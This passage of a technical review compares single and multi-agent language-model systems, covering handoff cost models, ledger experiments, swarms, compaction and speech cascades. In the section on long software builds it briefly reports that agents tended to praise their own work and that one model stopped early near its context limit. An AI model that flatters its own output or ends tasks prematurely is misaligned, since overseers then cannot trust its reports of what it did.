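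If none of these faults occurred in successful runs, agents answered too early in about three-quarters of the failed runs and miscalculated despite having all the data in 58%. Agents therefore failed to collect information at least as often as they failed to reason with it, so the conclusion that they exchange information well is too strong.

The scores on individual problems show that reasoning matters too. Agents can find the largest number in the whole dataset if each sends the largest number in its share. They can also compute a checksum, a number used to detect changes in data, if each sends the checksum of its share. The messages can be equally short, yet DeepSeek averaged 93.3% on the first problem and 6.1% on the second. Text can convey either number exactly, so the main obstacle in the checksum problem was probably the calculation.

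The score on third-level problems also rose a little, from 11.5% to 17.8%, when Liu and colleagues added a round in which DeepSeek's agents discussed their strategy before exchanging data.

### Whether the boundary is to blame

The private facts in the hidden profile tasks are short sentences, which text can convey without loss. For example, an agent that knows about the fire can write "a fire has blocked the truck" for another agent to read. The failures are therefore selection and interpretation losses, not expression losses.

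A latent channel might still help by sending facts that the agent would not have chosen to mention, though pasting the agent's whole briefing into a text message would send them too. These extra facts may partly explain why internal states worked better than text when Draft-KV's senders had private evidence.

The hidden profile results still support step 3 of the five-step argument, that one model doing the whole task avoids a loss. A single agent with all the facts gets nearly every answer right, and it doesn't have to decide what to tell other agents or whom to believe. Those decisions arise only when the facts are divided, so the loss still comes from the boundary between agents. A wrong answer from a group is just as bad for the user even if the agents had the words to share the facts.

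These results don't show that the loss is a fixed property of text, however, because a better model removed most of it in Anthropic's experiment. All the models communicated in text, but Mythos 5 fell about 15 points short of the single agent, while the others fell short by roughly 64 to 83.

Models may not automatically get better at combining facts divided between them as they become more capable. Anthropic found that groups performed better when their models had greater general ability, but Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when given all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups did. Mansuri and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested used evidence better but shared it more selectively. They suggest training that rewards agents for sharing information, since training an agent only to reach the right answer by itself does not reward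 sharing.

Developers can also change the rules for how agents communicate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that each served a different user but shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, users did worse with one agent each than with a single agent serving everyone. But a program that blocked agents from placing the food order until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than rerunning the task did. The users also had different wishes, so part of the gap may come from conflicting goals instead of missing information.

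Forced disclosure works well in HiddenBench because there is little to disclose. The evacuation task contains 11 facts, and any agent can read them all. If 100 agents each had a long document, full disclosure would require every agent to read all 100, so the work would no longer be divided. The agents would have to choose what to send instead, and even a capable sender can't always know which details another agent will need.

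### Shared work in swarms

Anthropic also tested much larger groups, called swarms, on two software projects. In the first, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They could discuss their work on a forum and review one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

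With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found about three times as many per token, but roughly half of its 266 were outside the core code, and the independent agents were restricted to that code. Within the core code, the swarm found about five flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable, and because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, the difference could be due to chance.

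The two methods shared only 12 finds, because the swarm chose where to search and its agents came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Coordination could therefore still help agents decide where to look. But an agent could find a flaw without knowing what the others had found, and an agent that missed one didn't damage another's work.

In the second project, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, in which each part of the code had to work with the others. To change the shared code, an agent submitted a pull request, a proposed change to be merged into the main version. If two agents changed the same code in incompatible ways, someone had to reconcile the changes before both could be merged.

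Swarms of 80 agents running the older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them, and often abandoned requests that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, merged most of its changes while also working on files that other agents had written.

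Assigning roles to the agents or putting one in charge made little difference, and all the games were poor. Anthropic attributes the poor quality partly to the models' bad taste in game design, which better coordination wouldn't fix. No single agent built the same game for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much dividing the work lowered the quality. It does show that agents can coordinate badly even when they share code, which text represents exactly. An agent could read every line the others had merged and still not know which lines they were about to change.

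## Long tasks, full contexts and handoffs

In the hidden profile tasks, a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but the facts fitted in a few sentences. An agent that works for hours can collect tens of thousands of tokens of documents, tool output and earlier reasoning, and it may fail to use a fact it needs even when that fact is in its context. Long tasks are therefore the hardest test of step 3, that one model doing the whole task avoids the loss at a boundary, and of step 4, that dividing the work gains nothing that makes up for that loss.

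### Accuracy as the context grows

Context degradation is the fall in a model's accuracy as its context grows longer or noisier. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, by Akshit Anchan and Nayonika Sen, reviews the evidence for it. Modarressi and colleagues tested thirteen models, and eleven scored less than half as well at 32,000 tokens as with short contexts. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Hong and colleagues found a decline in eighteen commercial models, though its size varied with the task and the model.

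Yufeng Du and colleagues found that models became less accurate as their context grew, even when they had found the relevant passage, so better search would not remove the whole effect. Sinha and colleagues found that in long tasks with many steps, models also made more mistakes when their context already contained some. Unlike an agent that continues in the same context, a fresh agent sees only the mistakes that its predecessor passes on.

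The size of the decline also depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, 100 arithmetic problems at five context lengths, from about 100 to 63,000 tokens, using prose without digits as padding. The model gave a wrong number in 3.5 to 6.0% of its answers, with no clear trend. But the instructions at the top also asked for a final line in a fixed format, and the share of answers without that line rose from zero to 25.5%. Of the 51 answers that lacked the line at the greatest length, 47 still had the right number.

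A program that read only the final line would have rejected all 51. Anchan and Sen expect that repeating the instruction next to the question would prevent many of these failures, but they didn't test this. If it works, a developer could fix this kind of degradation without a second agent.

### The cost of a full context against the cost of a handoff

A developer can keep contexts short by passing the work to a fresh agent from time to time, but the fresh agent has only a summary of what came before. Anchan and Sen built a model of this trade-off. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon(c)$ when the context holds $c$ tokens, they define its cost as

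$$g(c) = -\log\big(1 - \varepsilon(c)\big).$$

When $g$ is small, it is close to the failure rate, so $g = 0.02$ means a failure rate of about 2%. In this model, steps fail independently at a given context length and the task succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is the sum of $g$ over all steps.

Suppose the task description takes up $c_0$ tokens and each step adds $k$. A single agent has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in its context at step $t$. If a new agent takes over after every step, it has the task description, a summary of $s$ tokens and the material for its own step, however far the task has gone. Each handoff has a cost $h$, which is the handoff loss once the benefit of the shorter context has been taken out. Over $L$ steps, the totals are

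$$G_{\text{single}} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} g(c_0 + kt),$$

$$G_{\text{divided}} = g(c_0 + k) + (L-1)\big[g(c_0 + s + k) + h\big].$$

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that enters transactions in a ledger. The task description is 1,000 tokens long, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300. The cost of a step is $g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c$, and $h$ is 0.02. They chose these numbers for illustration.

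At step $t$, the single agent's cost is 0.007 + 0.002$t$. A fresh agent always has 1,700 tokens in its context, which gives a cost of 0.0105, or 0.0305 with the handoff. From step 12 onwards, the fresh agent's step is the cheaper one. By then, however, the divided system has made ten handoffs that cost more than they saved. The difference between the two totals is

$$G_{\text{single}} - G_{\text{divided}} = \sum_{t=2}^{L} (0.002t - 0.0235) = (L-1)(0.001L - 0.0215).$$

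This is positive when $L$ is greater than 21.5, so the divided system starts to win at 22 steps. For any cost curve that rises in a straight line with slope $\lambda$, the condition is

$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

If the handoff loss doubles to 0.04, the threshold rises to 41.5 and the divided system starts to do better at 42 steps. If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, a fresh agent has no advantage and each handoff still incurs the loss $h$. The single agent then does better at every length, consistent with the dominance theorems.

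Handing off after every step is not the best way to divide this ledger. An agent that handles several transactions pays for one handoff and keeps a fairly short context throughout. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about $\sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which is 4.5 here. The formulas give these chances of completing the whole ledger without an error:

| Transactions | Single agent | New agent after every step | New agent after every five steps |
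|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 55.5% | 71.0% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

With five steps per agent, the divided system is ahead from eight transactions onwards, so the figure of 22 applies only to the most wasteful way of dividing the task. The number of steps per agent can also determine whether dividing the task ever helps. In another of Anchan and Sen's examples, where the failure rate levels off in long contexts, division with one step per agent never saves enough to offset the handoffs. With two steps per agent, it is ahead at every length from 28 steps.

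The model leaves out recovery from mistakes. An agent that enters a wrong amount may notice and correct it later, and is more likely to do so if its context still includes the original transaction. Accounting for recovery would favour the single agent.

### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then tested the model with real ledgers, again using GPT-OSS-20B. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000, and the agent had to report the new balance after every transaction. Some transactions depended on earlier ones. A release, for instance, returned money put on hold three to twelve steps earlier. It gave only the number of the hold, so the agent had to look up the amount.

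The single agent did the whole ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions, then wrote a note for the next agent. Anchan and Sen told each agent to include in the note the balance, every open hold, and the numbers and amounts of the last twelve transactions.

The single agent's measured failure rate rose with the length of its context, from 2.7% per step below 2,000 tokens to 11.2% between 8,000 and 10,000, 29.4% between 20,000 and 25,000, and 70.7% above 36,000. The invented curve gives only about 19% at 41,000 tokens. Performance also fell much more steeply than on the padded arithmetic problems, where the model could ignore everything except the question.

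To measure the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen ran twelve transactions and then ran the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Agents with the full history failed at 5.2% of the scored steps, and those with a typical note failed at 2.0%. The agents with the note did better because it was so much shorter than the full history. After correcting for context length, Anchan and Sen estimated the handoff loss at 0.036, compared with 0.077 for shorter notes and 0.015 for longer ones.

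From these two measurements, the model predicted that five-step agents would start to outperform the other system at 10 transactions. Anchan and Sen ran both systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. They counted a ledger as a success if every scored step was right and every handoff note gave the balance correctly.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Five-step agents, predicted | Five-step agents, observed |
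|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system did better than the single agent at all three lengths, and no prediction was off by more than 9 percentage points. It also reached the correct final balance more often, in 64%, 18% and 10% of ledgers, compared with 49%, 4% and 0% for the single agent.

This is direct evidence against step 4 for long tasks. Both systems had the same limit of 512 tokens per step, not counting notes. At 20 transactions, the divided system wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly because of its notes. At 100 transactions, each system wrote about 10,000 tokens per ledger, but the single agent read 2.0 million input tokens, compared with 0.2 million for the divided system. The divided system therefore did better with about a tenth of the total tokens, though much of a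 single agent's rereading can be cheap cached input.

The test is weaker evidence about the crossover itself. Measurement uncertainty puts the predicted crossover anywhere between 6 and 27 transactions, and the shortest ledgers had 20. Anchan and Sen never ran the short ledgers on which the single agent should win. The handoff loss may also have been zero, since its interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18. The inputs to the prediction came from separate runs, but Anchan and Sen decided how to analyse them only after all the runs were complete. One of those decisions was to leave out percentage fees, because a wrong balance makes every later fee wrong too.

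The task also made handoffs unusually easy. No transaction referred back more than twelve steps, and the note had to list the last twelve transactions and every open hold, so a correct note contained everything the next agent could need. In the refund example, the planner had no such list, and it didn't know that the solver would find two price lists for March.

Finally, the results come from one small model, on its lowest reasoning setting, doing one kind of task. A model with a flatter curve would have a later crossover. Two results from larger models are consistent with this pattern, though. The agent team that Jwalapuram and colleagues designed for their share-price problems did much better than GPT-5 alone, and when Tran and Kiela damaged most of the text, their chain overtook the single agent. Neither study measured a handoff loss, so they can't show where a crossover would be.

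### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes the most extreme case of division so far. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. MAKER gave each move to a separate agent with only the information needed for that move, and it made no errors.

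At this length, almost any handoff loss $h$ would make the task fail. Even if no agent chose a wrong move, the chance of success would be at most $e^{-(L-1)h}$. With the ledger's handoff loss of 0.02, that limit is about $e^{-21{,}000}$. For an even chance of success, $h$ has to be below about 0.0000007.

MAKER meets this condition because it passes on the complete position of the disks instead of a summary. The next correct move depends only on that position, so the agents can ignore earlier moves. Each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs, and size fixes their order on a peg, so there are $3^{20}$ possible positions. About 32 bits are enough to identify one, and a line of 20 digits can convey it exactly. The agents may have computed far more than that for each move, but the next agent doesn't need the rest.

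The agents' own mistakes were the other danger. For each move, MAKER collected answers from several agents until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of the others. Voting takes fewer attempts when each agent makes only one move. If an agent is right 90% of the time on one move, it takes an average of 1.1 attempts to get a correct answer. If each agent had to make 20 moves in a row, only 12% of attempts would be entirely correct, and the average would rise to 8.2. According to Anchan and Sen, the error rate per move stayed flat as the puzzle grew because no agent's context got longer.

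MAKER shows that agents can pass a task's state along as text a million times without losing anything the task needs. Few tasks have a state so small and easy to write down. When an agent has spent an afternoon looking for a fault in a large program, the next agent may need to know which explanations the first ruled out, which files seemed suspicious and why. No fixed list exists of what to include, so whoever writes the summary has to guess.

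### Which tasks are cheap to divide

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) worked out how much agents must communicate on three kinds of task. They split an input of length $N$ equally among $w$ agents, modelled as idealised transformers that can reason in text and send one another single tokens. The table shows how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors.

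| Task | Total computation | Time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | $w$ | Constant | Constant |
| Track a state through $N$ changes | $N$ | $N/w + \log w$ | $w$ |
| Follow a chain of $k$ linked facts | $wk$ | $k$ | $k$ |

Looking up a value is the easiest case. Every agent searches its own part of the input for the key, and the one that finds it reports the value. More agents can search a larger input without increasing communication.

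Tracking a state takes more messages, but the agents can save time by working in parallel. Suppose four agents check whether the string 11100100 contains an odd number of ones. Each reads two digits and reports 1 for odd or 0 for even, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0. Combining the reports in pairs gives 1 and 1, and combining those gives 0, so the number of ones is even. With 1,024 digits and 32 agents, the time falls from about 1,024 steps to about 37. Agents can total a ledger of deposits and withdrawals in much the same way, by adding up separate parts and then combining the totals. A percentage fee makes this harder, because it depends on the balance when the fee is charged.

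Following a chain of facts is the hardest case, because adding agents increases communication without speeding up the work. If the task is to find the friend of b's boss, one agent may know that a is b's boss, and another that c is a's friend. The second agent can't tell that its fact matters until it learns that a is b's boss. A summary it wrote before then would probably leave the fact out. This kind of selection loss caused most failures in the hidden profile tasks.

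Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that one agent can do the work of any such group with the same total computation, up to a constant factor, by playing each agent in turn. Using several agents can therefore save time, but it can't reduce the total computation by more than a constant factor. Saving time also requires communication, because a single agent could already do in constant time any task that needs only a constant amount of communication, however many agents share it. The theory assumes that agents never make mistakes, however long their context is, so it doesn't include the benefit that decided the ledger test.

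The time that a team saves is the subject of Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, who apply the theory of computer networks to teams of agents. Their starting point is Amdahl's law. If a share $p$ of the work can run in parallel, then $n$ agents can finish at most

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

times as fast as one.

| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Greatest speed-up with five agents | Greatest speed-up with any number |
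|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

Mieczkowski and colleagues drew two predictions from this theory. Teams should gain most on tasks whose parts don't depend on one another. Agents that choose their own work should get in one another's way more often than agents with assigned work, but should be held back less when one of them is slow. To test both predictions, they had teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 work on coding projects with 20 parts each. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November.

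Both predictions held. Projects with mostly independent parts gained the most speed, though usually less than the law allows, and projects with long chains of dependent parts gained almost none. The median speed-up was 1.36 for teams with assigned work and 0.88 for teams that chose their own, so the latter were typically slower than one agent. Agents that chose their own work overwrote one another's files and started on parts before the code those parts relied on was ready. Their projects failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 when the work was assigned. But these teams spent less time waiting for the slowest agent, because a faster one could pick up its unfinished work.

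The results are less favourable to teams when judged by success at equal compute rather than by speed. On the projects with the most dependent parts, teams with assigned work used on average 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast. A developer who can wait would do better with one agent on such projects, unless the project is long enough for the agent's context to become a problem.

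### Agents that summarise their own history

A single agent can also shorten its context through compaction. It writes a summary of its earlier work, the program deletes the original text, and the same agent continues from the summary. Anchan and Sen note that such an agent has the same handoff loss as a team.

Their formula includes the length of the context, the number of handoffs and the loss from each one, but not who reads the summary. So in the invented ledger, a single agent that replaces its history with a 300-token summary after every five transactions has the same 71.0% chance of completing 20 transactions as a chain of four agents. One reason is that when the program deletes the earlier text, the KV cache for that text is lost too, so the agent has to read its own summary just as a fresh copy of the model would.

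The two designs still differ in what the text contains. Agents in a team usually have different instructions, so the one writing a summary may not know what the reader will do with it. An agent that compacts its own history keeps its goal and tools, and the program may leave the most recent messages in place, but a developer could give a fresh agent the same goal, tools and messages.

Step 3 of the argument therefore holds only while the whole task fits in one context and the model can use all of it. On longer tasks, every design has to compress something. The developer can decide where to compress, how much to keep, and whether an agent can get the original back. It is better to compress where one piece of work is complete and the next needs only its result, as in MAKER, than in the middle of a calculation.

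In March 2026, Anthropic described how it had chosen between compaction and handoffs for agents that build software over several hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction didn't solve the problem, so the developers started a fresh agent at intervals and gave it a structured record of the work so far. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so the developers went back to one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, they also stopped dividing the project into separate stages, but they kept a separate agent to test the finished program because agents tended to praise their own work.

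These changes fit the prediction that better use of long contexts makes handoffs less worthwhile. But they come from a developer's account of what worked on a few projects, which doesn't include a measured curve or a comparison at equal compute.

Compaction does the most damage when the original text cannot be recovered. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, from April 2026, points out that it is hard to know which tokens an agent will need later. The system it describes keeps a complete log of events outside the model's context, and the agent can read any part of it. Some information that would have been lost can therefore be retrieved later. In the refund example, a solver with access to such a log could have looked up the customer's letter and found the delivery date. It would still have needed a reason to look, and nothing in the planner's message suggested that a second price list existed.

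By October 2026, Anthropic was advising companies to move the work of many subagents back into the main agent (*Building agents*, 2026). The article describes companies that gave each team or type of problem its own subagent, so the system came to resemble the company's organisation chart. In several of these companies, a single agent that loaded specialised instructions when needed often did better than either a group of subagents or one agent with a very long prompt, and was often cheaper and faster. According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German news report on the article, one problem is that each handoff is a summary that loses detail.

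The advice comes from Anthropic's work with unnamed customers, and the only measurement the article reports is that one customer's system became about twice as fast. The article still recommends subagents when a long context measurably lowers a single agent's performance, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts won't be needed afterwards, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

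An agent can also partly avoid having to choose between a full context and a summary by loading the original instructions, but only those the current step requires. Trimming what each step adds to the context has a similar effect. If each transaction in the invented ledger added 200 tokens instead of 400, and the agent lost nothing it needed, a single agent would stay ahead of one-step agents until 44 transactions instead of 22.

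## Capabilities divided between different models

The agents that passed ledgers to one another were copies of one small model, as were the workers in Tran and Kiela's chain and most of the debaters, so any of them could have done any other's job. Step 5 of the argument concerns systems whose parts can do different things, such as a speech recogniser and a language model. Results from copies may not apply to those systems.

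### What copies of one model leave untested

Suppose a task requires both German and chemistry. One component, the translator, can handle German but not chemistry, and the other, the chemist, can handle chemistry but only in English.

Copies of one model differ only in what they have read, so a developer can remove the boundary between them by putting all the text into one context. To remove the boundary between a translation model and a chemistry model, the developer has to train one model with both abilities. A comparison of that model with the original pair then reflects differences in training as well as the removal of the boundary.

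Experiments with copies of one model could understate how much is lost when different specialists communicate in text. A chemistry model can't rebuild a translation model's internal state from its text, as a copy of the translation model could. The translation model may also omit details that the chemistry model needs. For example, it might translate the German word "Natron", which means baking soda, as just "soda", which can also mean washing soda, a different compound. However, a specialist may do its own part better than a generalist of the same size, and an experiment with copies can't measure that gain.

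A few of the earlier experiments combined different models, including the mixed teams that Ann and colleagues tested and the pairs in Draft-KV. Those were all general-purpose language models, so they differed more in strength than in type.

### Speech as a transcript or as sound

Speech systems are the clearest example of dividing capabilities between models. In a cascade, a recogniser transcribes the speech, and a language model that can't process audio works from the transcript. In an end-to-end system, an encoder, often taken from a recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, turns the sound into vectors, and an adapter converts them into a form that the language model accepts in place of token embeddings. The end-to-end design therefore resembles a latent channel between two specialised models, except that developers can train the parts together.

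A transcript leaves out tone and emphasis. A customer who says "I didn't order 120 hinges" may mean that someone else placed the order if she stresses "I", or that the quantity is wrong if she stresses "120". The transcript also omits the recogniser's uncertainty, for example if "fifteen" was only slightly more likely than "fifty". A standard recogniser couldn't describe the customer's tone if asked, so by the follow-up test the loss of tone is an expression loss. Language can still describe tone, since a different component could write "said hesitantly".

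Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines the loss for a task with correct answer $Y$ as

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y),$$

where $A$ is the audio and $T$ the transcript. This is the gap from the data processing inequality, with the audio as the context and the transcript as the message. It should be near zero when the words determine the answer, as in sorting news stories by topic, and larger when the answer depends on tone.

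### Tasks that depend mainly on the words

*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 translation systems on 16 benchmarks and found that cascades were still the most reliable overall. Native speakers also rated the output of one leading system of each design. The cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100 and led in five of the eight language directions, while the end-to-end model, Voxtral, averaged 80.4.

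Those two systems contained different language models, which could explain such a small difference. Papi and colleagues therefore built four cascades around Qwen3, the model underlying the end-to-end Qwen3-Omni. The table gives scores on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Test and direction | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper and Qwen3 | Best cascade with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
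| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

When both used the same underlying language model, the end-to-end system beat the Whisper cascade on all seven tests. It beat the best cascade on five of them, but never by more than 1.4 points. According to Papi and colleagues, when two systems differ by 2 points, human judges agree with xCOMET's ranking 90% of the time.

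The choice of recogniser can matter far more. On WMT, which uses YouTube clips with background noise, replacing the recogniser Whisper with SeamlessM4T lowered the cascade's score from 65.0 to 35.8. Both cascades passed text to the same language model, so most of what they lost on this test came from transcript quality.

More stages give errors more chances to build up. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) tested systems that produce spoken translations. On one set of translations into English, a cascade of recogniser, translator and speech synthesiser scored 0.646 for text quality, compared with 0.838 for Qwen3-Omni. But a cascade with only two stages scored highest on another measure, which is based on a transcript of the spoken output. In translations out of English, the end-to-end systems sounded more natural, with ratings of 4.32 and 3.65, compared with 2.66 and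 2.41 for the cascades.

A system can answer spoken requests better from a transcript than from the audio. *AzeroS* (2026) reports VoiceBench scores for systems based on Qwen2.5 models. The text-only system scored 77.5 and the cascade, which works from a transcript, scored 76.1. The end-to-end model scored 72.9, even though it had the full audio.

Billa's results suggest why direct access to sound adds so little. For each of three open end-to-end systems, Billa built a matching cascade by pairing Whisper with the same language model the system uses, then compared their answers one by one. Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ultravox, one of the three systems, reached 0.93 with its cascade on news topics, and when both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. In a question about where to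 find a mountie, both mistook "mountie" for "Amante" and lost the clue that pointed to Canada.

Words from the transcript became readable in Ultravox's later layers. Removing the patterns that predicted text reduced its accuracy to almost zero on every task, while removing the same number of random dimensions lowered accuracy on news topics by only 4.0 points. Ultravox therefore seems to produce an internal transcript and reason from it. Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with kappas of 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks that depend on words, so this description fits some end-to-end designs less well than others.

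Studies disagree about whether cascades or end-to-end systems cope better with noise. With background voices as loud as the speaker, Billa's main cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the end-to-end systems lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the three tasks. Papi and colleagues found that nearly all the end-to-end systems coped with noise at least as well as the cascades. The cascades' recognisers sometimes produced text that wasn't in the speech, and the language models translated it because they had no access to the recording. The tasks may explain the disagreement, because Billa's systems chose from a few labels, whereas translation requires nearly every word.

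*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of failure. In noisy recordings, an end-to-end model often identified the speaker's intent when the transcript was badly wrong. But in one case it identified the type of request correctly and changed "rap" to "rock", while the cascade had a correct transcript and kept "rap".

### Tasks that depend on tone

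End-to-end systems should have their greatest advantage when the answer depends on how someone speaks. *AzeroS* reports that they did much better than cascades on AIR-Bench, which tests emotion and speaking style. Billa's results were less favourable to them. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B identified the emotion in 51.8% of lines from the television series *Friends*, compared with 30.2 to 43.6% for the three open end-to-end systems and 51.9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. On sarcasm, where guessing gives about 50%, the cascade scored 60.0%, the open systems 52.8 to 61.0%, and Gemini 68.1%. The systems use different language models, so Gemini's lead doesn't isolate the effect of what the transcript loses.

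*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tone changes what an assistant does. In each of 480 scenarios, a simulated customer has three needs that she doesn't mention at first, and the assistant has to find the best of 11 options. For example, a customer looking for a cheap flight may prefer to travel by day. If the assistant suggests a night flight, she says only "That could work...", in a hesitant voice. An assistant that notices the hesitation can ask what is wrong, while one that reads only the words may take them for agreement.

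| What the assistant received | Success |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% |
| Transcript and a written label that the model inferred from the audio | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct label | 40.5% |

The figures are averages for two 7B models that process audio. The label recorded only whether the customer's objection was resolved. In a separate test, one of the models inferred the label correctly from the audio 85% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The model could therefore detect the hesitation but rarely used it until the judgement was in writing.

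This matches the idea of usable information, since a short text can help more than the richer signal behind it. However, the result depends on a favourable set-up. The researchers knew that the assistant needed one yes-or-no judgement, and they gave the model a separate step to make it. The voices were synthetic, and larger models may use audio better. Still, the 0.8-point gain from adding raw audio greatly understates the value of what the transcript left out. Among five text-only models, the correct label raised success by 36.8 points when the customer only hinted at her needs by tone, but by 6.3 points when she stated them.

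### Images described in captions

In a caption cascade, one model describes an image in words, and a text model reasons from the description. In an end-to-end system, the language model instead receives vectors from an image encoder and can attend to different parts of the picture after reading the question.

Pictures have no standard written form as speech does, so the captioner has to choose what to mention. Suppose the hinge customer attaches a photograph and the captioner writes "a box of steel hinges, several with bent pins". If the refund depends on a batch number printed on the box, the text model can't recover that number from the caption. This is a selection loss if the captioner could have read the number. The exact shape of a crack may be harder to put into words, in which case losing it would be an expression loss.

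The captioner could do better if it received the refund question first, or if the text model could query it for details. The same change helped in Chu and Shen's manual task, where the agent with the manual sent the right entry once it had the error code. Each further question requires another call, though, and the text model has to detect that something is missing. A caption can also have an advantage over image vectors, because any text model can compare a written batch number with a list of recalled batches.

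### Mixtures of language models

Language models with different strengths can also share a task. In a mixture of agents, several models answer the same question and another model, the aggregator, combines their answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) found that using different models consistently gave better results. But a fair comparison must also include the same number of answers from the best single model.

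*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared combining answers from six different models with combining six answers from the best of those models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions, the six-model mixture won 59.1% of comparisons against reference answers, while the best model alone won 65.7%. The weaker models lowered the average quality of the answers, and the variety they added didn't make up for it.

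The more relevant test used a general model, a coding model and a mathematics model. Li and colleagues averaged their accuracy on three benchmarks, each suited to one of the models.

| Source of the six answers | Aggregator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The coding model, best on average | General model | 59.7% |
| Three from the mathematics model and three from the coding model | General model | 60.0% |
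| The best model for each benchmark | General model | 62.7% |
| The best model for each benchmark | The same specialist | 63.8% |

Only two of the 13 mixtures beat repeated answers from the coding model, and the larger gain was 0.35 points. Sending each question to the right specialist worked better, but this required knowing which benchmark the question came from.

The last two rows also show the effect of which model reads the answers. On the coding benchmark, accuracy was 50.8% when the general model combined six answers from the coding model, and 52.6% when the coding model combined them. Interpretation loss could explain part of that difference, although the coding model may also have solved some problems again itself. In mathematics, the specialist scored 69.6% with a single answer, but 68.4% when the general model combined six. This fits a result by Maryanskyy and colleagues, cited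 in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, that variety in a team helps only if whatever selects the final answer is good enough.

None of these questions required two specialities at once, so one model could always answer each one alone. The experiment shows that choosing the right specialist beats mixing several, but it provides little evidence about problems that no single specialist can solve.

In *Handoff Curves*, Matos, Liu and Zhang (2026) compared picking a model at the start of a task with switching models during it. They used three Qwen models of different sizes and recorded 34,204 complete runs, including repeated runs of the same task with the switch at different steps. Their main comparison did not establish that allowing a later switch was better than choosing well at the start. The models again differed mostly in strength, so there was little reason to divide a task between them.

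### Taking over another model's work

A team may still have to change models partway through a task, for instance when a cheap model gets stuck. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues studied this in *The Handoff Tax* (2026) on 500 software-repair tasks. They used two pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger Sol. The new model always received the task and the files as its predecessor had left them, but the researchers varied how much of the earlier conversation it saw.

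They measured how much of the difference between the two models each handoff recovered:

$$Q = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{weak}}}{R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{weak}}}.$$

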